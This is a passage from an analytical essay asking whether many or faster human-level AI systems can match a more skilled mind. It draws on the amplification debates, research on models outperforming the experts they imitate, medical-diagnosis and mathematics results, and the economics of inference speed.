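In an exchange about Go, Yudkowsky described a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to start where the first one ends up and continue from there, but it would level off too, because it has no outside measure of which moves are better. AlphaGo could keep improving because its search was an algorithm that developers understood and could extend, and because it had an exact measure of success. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better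 than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face. If people instead converge too early, as Yudkowsky's network does, the million copies will agree on wrong answers.

Yudkowsky then raised a problem that would arise if a group did succeed. Pressed on what such a group would look like, Christiano had described people who live for a day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that it might understand something none of its members understood, in which case their good intentions wouldn't control what it did with the knowledge. Christiano answered that he wanted to start with agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them in ways that added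 ability without adding harmful aims, so his case for safety didn't assume that good members make a good group.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreeing about imitation. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to beat a great Go player than to copy one so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. His imitators would "mess up all over the place", and amplification would have to make up for that as well. This makes the plan harder, because each round has to gain more from teamwork than it loses in copying.

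Some readers argued about how short the working lives could be. One sceptic granted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably do what a single scientist does in a year, using about 1,900 times as much labour. But the sceptic thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not replace one scientist with a week, despite having 10,000 times as many minutes in total. In a week, a newcomer can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it. Ten minutes leaves no time for that, and the scientists become "human transistors". A defender of the plan replied that the group could divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person might track one constraint on a theory while somebody else tracked another, and nobody would hold the whole theory in mind.

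Another comment predicted that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations of people splitting up such problems without acting like transistors. Two years later the same commenter admitted that the demonstrations hadn't appeared, but reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics. Their absence counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, though the slow pace of research projects may explain it better. In *Prize for probable problems*, his call for objections to his approach, Christiano himself wrote that one of the obstacles that might kill it was that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break up safely.

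### Small steps from 100 to 1,000

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano called a barrier of this kind an obstruction, meaning a measure of ability that the procedure can't always increase. There is a neat argument that hard barriers are unlikely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *How might we solve the alignment problem*, set it out while asking whether weaker AI systems could help people to oversee a superintelligence. Suppose that enough agents with an IQ of 100, given enough time, can do anything that one agent with an IQ of 101 can do. Suppose that enough agents of 101 can do anything that one of 102 can, and so on. Then enough agents of 100 can do anything that an agent of 1,000 can. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the chain breaks, and explain why one point makes the difference between possible and impossible. (IQ tests don't measure anything close to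 1,000, so the number just stands for a much better mind.)

Carlsmith raised the problem that the same reasoning seems to imply enough mice, given enough time, could invent general relativity. He excluded cases where the mice are organised into a Turing machine or flail around until they hit on the answer. If the mice still fail, then somewhere between a mouse and Einstein, more minds and more time stop making up for lower quality of thought, and the same could happen again above Einstein.

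One reader compared the argument to weightlifting. No crowd of four-year-olds can lift the world-record weight, because there isn't room for them all to get their hands on it. This is true even though enough four-year-olds can lift anything a five-year-old can, enough five-year-olds can lift anything a six-year-old can, and so on up to the record holder. The reader thought hard problems are often like this, since nobody notices a connection between two parts of a problem unless one person has both in mind.

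The same example shows a gap in the logic. Suppose ten agents of 100 can replace one agent of 101, and ten agents of 101 can replace one of 102. A hundred agents of 100 can then replace the agent of 102 only if they can replace a team of ten agents of 101, but the premise covers replacing only one. The gap closes if the things an agent of 101 can do include being a useful member of a team, but then each group of ten agents of 100 must follow the discussion, remember it and answer in time, as if they were one colleague. AI copies may be better at this than people, because they can share the same background and exchange messages quickly.

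It is also possible for a tiny difference in ability to matter enormously. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Carlsmith that the break comes where a mind makes errors faster than it can find and remove them. To see how this could work, suppose that fixing one error introduces $r$ new ones on average. Clearing up a single error then takes

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

fixes in total, as long as $r$ is below 1. That is 10 fixes when $r$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1.01 the expected number is infinite. So a mind just on the right side of the line can do the job very slowly, and a mind just on the wrong side can't do it at all. Extra workers can push $r$ down if they catch one another's mistakes, as the poodles did, but they are little help if they all make the same ones.

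A reply to Carlsmith that defended the small steps quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that scientific output falls exponentially as ability declines, rather than dropping suddenly at some point. He said that other people would have found general relativity later than Einstein did, once the data became overwhelming. But he also said that people at some levels of ability can't learn a field because they forget its skills faster than they pick them up, which is the same kind of threshold as Cotton-Barratt's.

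Even if the chain never breaks, it may be far too expensive to climb. If every extra point of IQ multiplies the number of agents needed by a fixed factor, the total grows exponentially:

| Agents needed per extra point | To match IQ 130 | To match IQ 1,000 | Points gained from 300 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times as many | 1.3 | About 7,700 | About 1,960 |
| 1.1 times as many | 17 | About $10^{37}$ | About 205 |
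| Twice as many | About 1 billion | About $10^{271}$ | About 28 |

The last column uses Karnofsky's 300 million copies. If each point doubles the number of copies needed, his whole population is equivalent to a single mind 28 points better than its members. The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Li reported would add about two points a year. Nobody knows what the factor is, or whether it stays the same from point to point, but the argument from small steps works just as well if the factor is very large.

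Christiano's plan tries to avoid needing so many copies. After each round, developers train a single new system to do what the group did, so the next group needs only a modest number of copies of the latest system rather than billions of the first one. If the training works, the number of copies stops multiplying, but the later systems are no longer human-level workers. Success would therefore show that quantity can be turned into quality, not that it can replace it. Christiano also thought the plan would almost certainly fail if it made a safe system even ten times slower than its rivals.

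Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about combining weaker systems, but accepted that people might have too few workers or too little time to do something that was possible in principle. His main interest was scalable oversight, which Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, defines as the problem of judging whether an AI's actions are good even when the AI is very smart. For oversight, a weaker group might only need to check the stronger mind's work, which is often easier than producing it. Yudkowsky's comparison with P and NP is consistent with this, since a mind can comprehend things it could never have invented. A large human-level population might therefore make good use of a brilliant idea once someone else has had it.

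### Tasks that stay at zero

If quantity can't replace quality, some tasks should stay at zero success however much human-level labour anyone adds. If the labour is only very expensive, success should be rare but not impossible. Let $p$ be the chance that one independent attempt succeeds. The coverage, which is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is correct, is then

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, a million attempts bring the coverage to 63%, but no number of attempts can raise it above zero if $p$ is zero.

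In 1996, Finney proposed a test that would give an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the Mensa tests, though he worried that cheating would be hard to prevent. A bigger problem is that the test uses average people, while developers would copy the best people they could, as Hanson pointed out. Copies of Einstein could presumably find general relativity. To show that quantity cannot replace quality even for such copies, someone would need a problem that no person could ever solve. Nobody can point to one with confidence, because an unsolved problem may just need more time. Researchers can instead test whether a weaker AI model ever solves the hardest problems a stronger one can solve when it gets thousands of times as many attempts.

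Even a long run of failures would not prove that $p$, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. If all $n$ attempts fail, a researcher can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After a thousand failures, $p$ could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would succeed about 900,000 times if each tried once.

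## The case that a model of many people surpasses each of them

Developers train a language model on text by millions of people, so it isn't obvious whose skill would limit the model's. In the arguments about fast copies and about minds that lack the right idea, an imitator is a copy of one person and can't exceed that person's skill.

People who hold the third position argue that such a model can be better than everyone it learned from. Part of this is easy to accept, because specialists in different fields publish what they know and a model can learn from all of them. How far this goes is less clear. A model that answered every question as well as the best specialist would still be using existing knowledge, and the people who doubt that quantity can replace quality are mostly concerned with new ideas.

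### Five ways past the demonstrators

The simplest of Cunningham's five mechanisms is averaging out noise. People's answers to the same question vary from day to day and from person to person, so a model that always gives the average answer avoids some of their mistakes.

The next argument is based on specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so most of the text about insects comes from people who know about insects. A model that predicts this text will answer questions about beetles like an entomologist and questions about rivers like a hydrologist, but it will also answer questions about star signs like an astrologer. In October 2023, Cunningham found that GPT-4 gave a serious list of Virgos' traits when asked about them.

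These two mechanisms could make an imitator better than the average person, the averaged crowd and the best single person. Cunningham thinks it would need one of the other three mechanisms to reach the super-strong grade, which means beating whoever is best on each question.

One of them is interpolation, where the model fills in the gaps between what different people know. Cunningham has a small mathematical model of this. Suppose the answer to every question combines three hidden numbers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and questions differ only in which to add and which to subtract. Let $w_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 3$ and $w_3 = 2$.

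| Question | Answer | Who has seen the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1+w_2+w_3$ | 10 | Ann and Ben |
| $w_1-w_2+w_3$ | 4 | Ann |
| $w_1+w_2-w_3$ | 6 | Ben |
| $w_1-w_2-w_3$ | 0 | Nobody |

Ann can compare her two answers and work out that $w_2$ is 3, but she knows only that the other two numbers add up to 7. Ben can work out that $w_3$ is 2, but he can't separate $w_1$ from $w_2$. Neither can answer the last question, but a model that learns from both sets of records can, because it has enough information to find all three numbers.

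The result depends on Ann and Ben recording only what they have seen. Suppose they also write down guesses for every other question, each splitting an unknown total evenly. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the average of their beliefs. It would answer 3 where Ann knows the answer is 4, and 4.5 where Ben knows it is 6, so it would do worse than Ann on her subject and Ben on his. Its answer to the last question would be −2.5, halfway between their wrong guesses.

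Cunningham had trouble finding a clear real-world example. GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text, so it could probably tell a Catalan speaker things that no Catalan speaker knew. A model might also translate between two languages when no living person speaks both, but he knew of no one who had confirmed this.

A model may also have better priors (assumptions about what patterns to expect). If astronomers' records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, a model trained to predict the records might pick it up. Whether its answers reflected the cycle would depend on the prompt. If someone asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included, but if given the start of a logbook entry for that date, it should predict what the astronomer will actually see. Simple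 statistical formulas have beaten experts at some clinical judgements since the 1950s, but Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people this way.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, such as people's ability to recognise a better answer than they could write. A model that can predict people's reactions captures this knowledge, and a program can use it to compare many drafts and find the one people should like best. Cunningham cites models whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he couldn't tell whether the human writers had been aiming at what the judges wanted. These models had also learned from people's ratings, so they weren't only imitating human writing.

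He called the evidence on this unclear, partly because of how researchers build tests. If the answer key for a set of photographs is what people say is in them, a model that sees better than people will lose marks where it is right and they are wrong. He suggested that testers take new photographs of dogs, so that they know a dog is there, or blur old ones.

### Why plain imitation only averages

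Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the idea a definition and then worked out when it can happen. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that an expert or model $f$ earns on a test, such as the share of questions it gets right. A model $\hat f$ trained on $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ transcends them if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

It has to beat the best single expert over the whole test, which is Cunningham's strong grade.

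A perfect imitator can't do this if all the experts answer the same questions equally often. It gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do between them, which amounts to picking an expert at random for every question. Its reward is therefore the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

If three lawyers score 50%, 60% and 70%, a model that imitates them by giving one of their answers at random, mistakes included, scores 60% on average. This doesn't contradict Cunningham's point about noise, because his model gives the experts' average answer every time.

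The solution is to change how the model picks its answers. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word or move, and a program then draws one. The temperature, $\tau$, controls the draw, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards zero, the program picks the most likely option more and more often, until it always picks that option.

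Suppose two chess players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one of them loses a queen and the other loses a rook. A model of both players gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. At 0.1 it finds the right move about 90% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

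In effect, the experts vote. Take five judges who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 \approx 0.68.$$

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 judges, it would be right about 98% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, a vote of five would do worse than any of them, at about 32%. Judges who learned from the same textbooks may also share mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

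Zhang and colleagues proved that the same method can work with a single demonstrator. If an expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, a model of that expert sampled at a low enough temperature never makes those random errors. A model can therefore outperform the one person it imitates, although it only avoids that person's careless mistakes and learns nothing they didn't know.

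They also proved a more surprising result about specialists who guess when they don't know the answer. Suppose ten experts each know a different tenth of a subject and guess at random on everything else, and every question has four possible answers. Each expert scores 32.5%. Averaged across the ten experts, the right answer to any question has a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%. The right answer is always slightly ahead, so a model at low temperature gets full marks. But this works only because the experts' guesses are spread evenly. If most of those guessing chose the same wrong answer, the model would give that answer too.

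### Chess players rated 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from the online chess server Lichess, which recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. Each game was a line of text containing only the moves and the result, without the rules, the board position or the players' skill levels. The researchers left out all players above a chosen rating, then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

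At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first model closer to 1450. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 450 points ahead should score about 93%, so the first model should have beaten even the best players it was trained on almost every time.

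Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points for the average move, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a terrible move, and each makes a different one. At the lower temperature, the model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

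A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes more random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes more of them. Players at the 1500 level also lack something else, which a vote among them can't supply because none of them has it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the games that included stronger players, as their explanation requires. They could do this only for positions that came up more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, where many games are decided.

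The limit may instead come from the size of the network. The first two models reached about the same level despite learning from different players, and 1500 may be about the highest rating a network of that size can reach without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the same three sets of games would help to settle the question. If the larger network also stalled at 1500, the lack of variety would seem to be the cause.

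Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures on a reading-comprehension test, with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the answers improved there too. Low temperature removes errors, but they acknowledged they had no evidence that it leads to new abstract reasoning or to solutions that a human expert couldn't find. The chess result doesn't show this either, because many people play better than 1500.

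### Experts who write about what they know

The proof that imitation only averages assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. Real experts don't, as Cunningham's specialization mechanism recognises, and this makes a big difference even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a tax lawyer is right 90% of the time about tax and 50% of the time about employment, and an employment lawyer is the reverse. Each scores 70% on a test that covers both equally. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a plain imitator of both scores

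$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%.$$

If they write equal amounts about everything, the model scores 70%, the same as each of them. If each writes mainly about the other's subject, its score drops to 58%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, proved a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the text on that question that $a$ writes. A plain imitator can transcend both experts only if

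$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

so that on the whole the better expert on a question is also the one who writes more about it. They call this route skill selection, as distinct from the skill denoising of the chess models. They add a third route, skill generalization, for questions that no single expert can answer.

To test all three, the researchers built an artificial world of facts. They started with a graph of real facts from Wikidata, in which people, places and occupations are points and the relations between them are lines. They had a language model replace all the names with invented ones, so that GPT-2, the small model they trained, could not have been trained on any of these facts before. They then simulated experts, each with a personal version of the graph in which some facts were corrupted, for instance by swapping one country for another. The experts wrote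 short paragraphs based on their versions, and the researchers checked how many true facts GPT-2 could complete after training on the paragraphs.

In the denoising test, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, GPT-2 got more than 80% right at zero temperature, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1, as the averaging proof predicts. The high score was possible because each question had many wrong answers, so about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 scattered their votes. On a yes-or-no question, the 80 would have outvoted the 20. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions are rarely so varied, so they tested selection separately.

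In that test, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas and gave each expert expertise covering 1% or 10% of all the facts. A separate setting controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. GPT-2 came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they rarely strayed from their expertise. Its score fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't understand.

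Outside the laboratory, people don't always write most about what they know best. Entomologists write most of the text on beetles, but Cunningham suspects that for conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, the people who write the most are among the least accurate. Developers can also weaken specialization by accident when they train a model further on answers by paid writers who aren't experts. The model may follow instructions better but lose some of what it had learned from specialists.

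Generalization was much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where somebody was born, when one expert knew the birthplace and a different one knew the capital. A larger model, with a billion parameters, learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the two-step questions, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers are common. Adding more varied wording to the training text raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the middle step raised it to over 60%. Once the model has named the country, some expert could have answered the remaining question, so the problem is again one of selection.

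Knowing both facts was therefore not enough for the model to combine them. It did better as it saw more two-step examples that each drew on a single expert's knowledge, but the researchers ran out of examples at 80,000. They also left out what they call skill discovery, which matters most to the doubters. Every right answer in their artificial world was either known to some expert or two short steps away, so the experiment did not test whether a model can solve problems that first require inventing something like calculus.

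### The burden of knowledge

A model that knows every field could be very valuable even if it discovers nothing new, because people are finding it harder to know more than one. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they either study longer or specialize more narrowly. In a 2009 article on the "death of the Renaissance man", Jones found that inventors were making their first invention at a later age, specializing more and working in larger teams. The specialists on such a team have to find one another and explain what they know, and some specialists may never realize that they need each other's knowledge.

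In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two groups of medical articles that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold cuts off the circulation to the fingers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these people, and a small controlled trial a few years later found that it did for some patients. Whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's is a two-step question of the kind Abreu and colleagues tested, with blood flow as the middle step.

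Swanson's argument depended mainly on breadth of reading, since Swanson was not a doctor and both halves of the argument were already in print. But any two large literatures share many terms, and most of the connections lead nowhere, so somebody has to judge which ones deserve a trial. Swanson did this alone, with a library. A model that did the same for every pair of diseases and treatments would have a quantitative advantage, because it would be faster and far more thorough.

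### Doctors without specialists

Microsoft has credited breadth for its medical AI beating human experts. In 2025 it tested MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes as imitating a panel of physicians who approach a case in different ways. Human doctors have to choose between knowing a little about everything and a lot about one thing. eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor* quotes Microsoft's explanation for the results: "AI doesn't face the trade-off."

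The company published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians started from a patient's first complaint and had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports the scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | Gap in points |
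|---|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

The gap shrinks by less than a third on more ordinary patients, though it should nearly vanish if knowledge of rare diseases explained all of it. Access to reference materials doesn't seem to close it either. The physicians in 2026 could use them, while those in the 2025 version, who worked on the same 304 journal cases, could not and got 19.9% right, according to eWeek. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but at face value the references raised the physicians' score by about 16 points, and the system was still 47 points ahead.

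So something besides breadth probably helped, perhaps patience or a better choice of questions. The tests the system chose would have cost a third to a half as much as the doctors' choices, so it didn't win by ordering every test available. We can't tell from the study which of the system's other habits made the difference.

The panel matters less than its design suggests. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 alone, with a short, simple prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and the panel added about four points. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that with the panel, the newer GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to almost 87% on the hard cases but stayed at around 85% on the emergency ones. The system's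 breadth is mostly in the underlying model. The panel is more like a way to get the model to use that breadth, much as writing down the middle step helped with two-step questions.

The comparison also left out the specialists and teams to whom hospitals normally send such hard cases, as UA.News points out. The system beat the average generalist, so it easily passed Cunningham's weak grade. Supporting the claim that it combines breadth with a specialist's depth would require something close to the super-strong test, with a cardiologist answering the heart cases and a neurologist the brain cases, and Microsoft didn't run one.

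### Points one unit apart

A mathematical result from May 2026 makes a better test, because specialists had worked on the problem for 80 years. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does surprisingly well if it is rescaled so that a well-chosen distance becomes the unit. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, a point well away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both $0^2+5^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. It has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Erdős used larger numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways to get slightly more than $n$ pairs, and conjectured that nobody could do much better. For any fixed $\delta$ above zero, he expected the count to eventually stay below $n^{1+\delta}$ as $n$ grew.

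OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The model replaced Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, which studies factorization beyond the ordinary whole numbers. Number theorists knew these tools well, but it came as a great surprise that they applied to distances in a plane. OpenAI had built the model for general use and had not designed it for mathematics.

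This looks like Swanson's method on a larger scale, and several of the mathematicians who checked the proof said something similar. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Timothy Gowers credits AI with an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics, which helps it find surprising connections. Daniel Litt suspects that specialization has caused mathematicians to miss some good results.

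But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four things that all had to happen, and only the last is clearly about breadth. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem and try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it. They also had to think that generalizing his grid was worth the effort, and know enough about number fields to see that existing theory could complete the argument.

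Jacob Tsimerman's experience is the best evidence that the fourth was not enough. He knew the number theory and had briefly looked for a counterexample of this kind. He considered number systems of ever-increasing degree, which turned out to be the key, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Sawin explains why nothing encouraged people to go on. Any fixed number system gives only Erdős's old bound as the set of points grows, and the improvement appears only when the number system keeps changing too. Tsimerman concluded that AI may have an edge because it can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

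Gowers tried to measure how hard a proof is by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. He thought the hints here would be quite short. They might start with "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction", then include Sawin's suggestion of using number systems of increasing degree. An expert could look up many of the other ideas. A solver with broad knowledge needs fewer hints, and with spare time it can guess the missing ones, since there are only $2^k$ possible hints of $k$ bits. This method wouldn't find a proof that needed a long series of surprising ideas. Gowers guessed that the 2010s solution to a related problem of Erdős's, on how few different distances $n$ points can have, needed such a series. He didn't expect mathematicians to keep their advantage on such proofs for long, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss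 as easier than they had looked.

The number of attempts also mattered. OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős problems, and this was one it solved. Litt notes that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from working through entire lists like this, whereas a human would choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Melanie Matchett Wood adds that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

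Wood also believes that the mathematicians who wrote the commentary would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, and if they had spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's proof. If so, the model's advantage was quantitative. It combined the knowledge of several specialists and applied it to a long shot, while nobody had any reason to assemble the human team. It's hard to be sure, because these mathematicians had already seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Arul Shankar, another of the group, thought the model had shown original and ingenious ideas, though he also called the proof a very "human" one. OpenAI describes the model as a reasoning model, and developers usually train those on results as well as on human text, so even the ingenuity may not have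 come from imitation.

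## Whether more time can replace more skill

Wood thought a team of mathematicians could have disproved Erdős's conjecture with enough time. If many hard problems are like this, a fast worker of ordinary skill could solve them by putting in hours that nobody else can spare. How far speed can substitute for skill depends partly on which of three things people mean by "fast".

Writing speed is how much text a model reads or produces per second. Task speed is how soon it delivers finished work, like the contract system's two-minute drafts. A fast model can also use the time before a deadline for extra steps of thought, so that it finishes no earlier but may do better work.

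A model that writes faster than a person thinks can still take longer to finish a task. Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed is about 8 tokens per second, so a model that writes 80 is ten times as fast by that measure. But GPT-5 uses far more tokens than a person on the same work. At 80 tokens per second, it would take between 2.8 and 28 hours to write the number of tokens Epoch AI found it uses on tasks that fill a person's eight-hour day. It could therefore finish about five hours before the person or twenty hours after.

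A model can also finish sooner by taking fewer unnecessary steps, without writing any faster, so some of what looks like speed is skill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's simulated timings for tasks that involve operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded on 72.6% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7%.

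### The price of a fast answer

AI developers charge extra for faster output. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $80 for a version that writes 2.5 times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the faster version a remarkably good deal. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-6 Astra is twice as fast at twice the price.

Generating text faster costs more because of how chips run these models. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes the same time whether it is serving one user or a hundred. Developers therefore serve many users in a batch. Suppose fetching takes 10 milliseconds and each user's token adds 0.1 milliseconds of calculation. With 100 users in the batch, each round takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens per second and the chip produces 5,000 in total. With 10 users,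 a round takes 11 milliseconds, so each user gets 91 tokens per second but the chip produces only 909. Each user's text arrives 1.8 times as fast, but each token uses 5.5 times as much of the chip's time.

The surcharge on the fast version of Fable 5.2 makes speed a worse bargain than it was for Hanson's ems, whose running cost was roughly proportional to their speed. The fast version costs twice as much per token and produces 2.5 times as many tokens per second, so an hour of output costs five times as much. The same money would pay for five sessions at normal speed, which together would produce twice as much text. The fast version is worth buying if somebody is waiting for the answer, or if the work can't be split among five sessions.

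### Work that has to happen in order

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained why some work can't be shared. He treated time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, and called it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it, and more inventors would not have changed that order. He noted that Intel could have doubled its research staff, though not easily, but had not done so to produce new chips twice as fast. He inferred that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. Shulman suggested another possible reason, that Intel was waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

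Suppose a project has 200 steps, each of which takes a person a week and needs the result of the step before. One person would finish in almost four years. A million copies of an AI system with the same skill, working at human speed, would also need almost four years, because only one copy could work at a time. A single copy working at 50 times human speed would finish in four weeks.

Computers can carry out very long sequences of operations. Yudkowsky calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about $10^{12}$ remarks long. A 2013 processor could carry out about $10^{14}$ operations in a row in a day, although each is far simpler than a remark. A neuron, by contrast, can fire only about a hundred times per second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence,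 even if billions of neurons take part in each step.

Language models have a similar limit on each token. GPT-3, for example, passes a token through 96 layers of calculation, one after another. Written reasoning gets around this because each new token can build on all the earlier ones, so a model that writes a thousand tokens before answering can carry out a much longer chain of calculation. A thousand copies that each write one token also do a lot of calculation, but no chain is longer than the one for a single token.

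At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. But by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and he accepted that fast thinkers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

### When a slower worker catches up

Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find the solution to a problem and a less skilled worker needs 3,000. If the less skilled worker runs 50 times faster, it finishes in

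$$\frac{3{,}000}{50} = 60 \text{ hours}$$

and beats the expert by 40. Any speed-up of more than 30 would be enough to win. But if the less skilled worker would never have found the solution, no speed-up helps, because it will still be looking when the expert has finished.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which kind of problem they have. Say the less skilled worker could eventually solve 40% of a set of problems and would never solve the rest. On the solvable ones, let the search take 3,000 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The share it solves within 100 hours at $s$ times human speed is then

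$$0.4\left(1-e^{-100s/3000}\right).$$

| Speed | Problems solved within 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Human speed | 1.3% |
| 10 times | 11% |
| 50 times | 32% |
| 500 times | 40% |
| 5,000 times | 40% |

The first 50-fold speed-up multiplies the results by about 25. A second would add only 8 percentage points, after which more speed would add nothing. An expert who can solve every problem in the set, taking 100 hours on average, would solve 63% in the same time.

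The gap between the two workers probably also depends on the problem. Suppose a problem that takes the expert $h$ hours takes the less skilled worker $h^2$ hours. A 10-hour problem then takes 100 hours, and a 100-hour problem takes 10,000. With a 50-fold speed-up, the less skilled worker finishes first when $h^2/50 < h$, which is when the problem takes the expert less than 50 hours. So the same worker, with the same speed and skill, could be far ahead on short problems and far behind on long ones.

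### Chess and Hex

Board games show most clearly how thinking time affects playing strength, because researchers can change the time, keep the program the same and count the wins. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had copies of his chess machine Belle play one another while looking different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra level of search (one move by one player) added roughly 200 rating points on average, and less at the deepest levels. An extra level takes about five or six times as long, so the gain was around 80 points for each doubling of thinking time. Later chess programs show the same shrinking gains.

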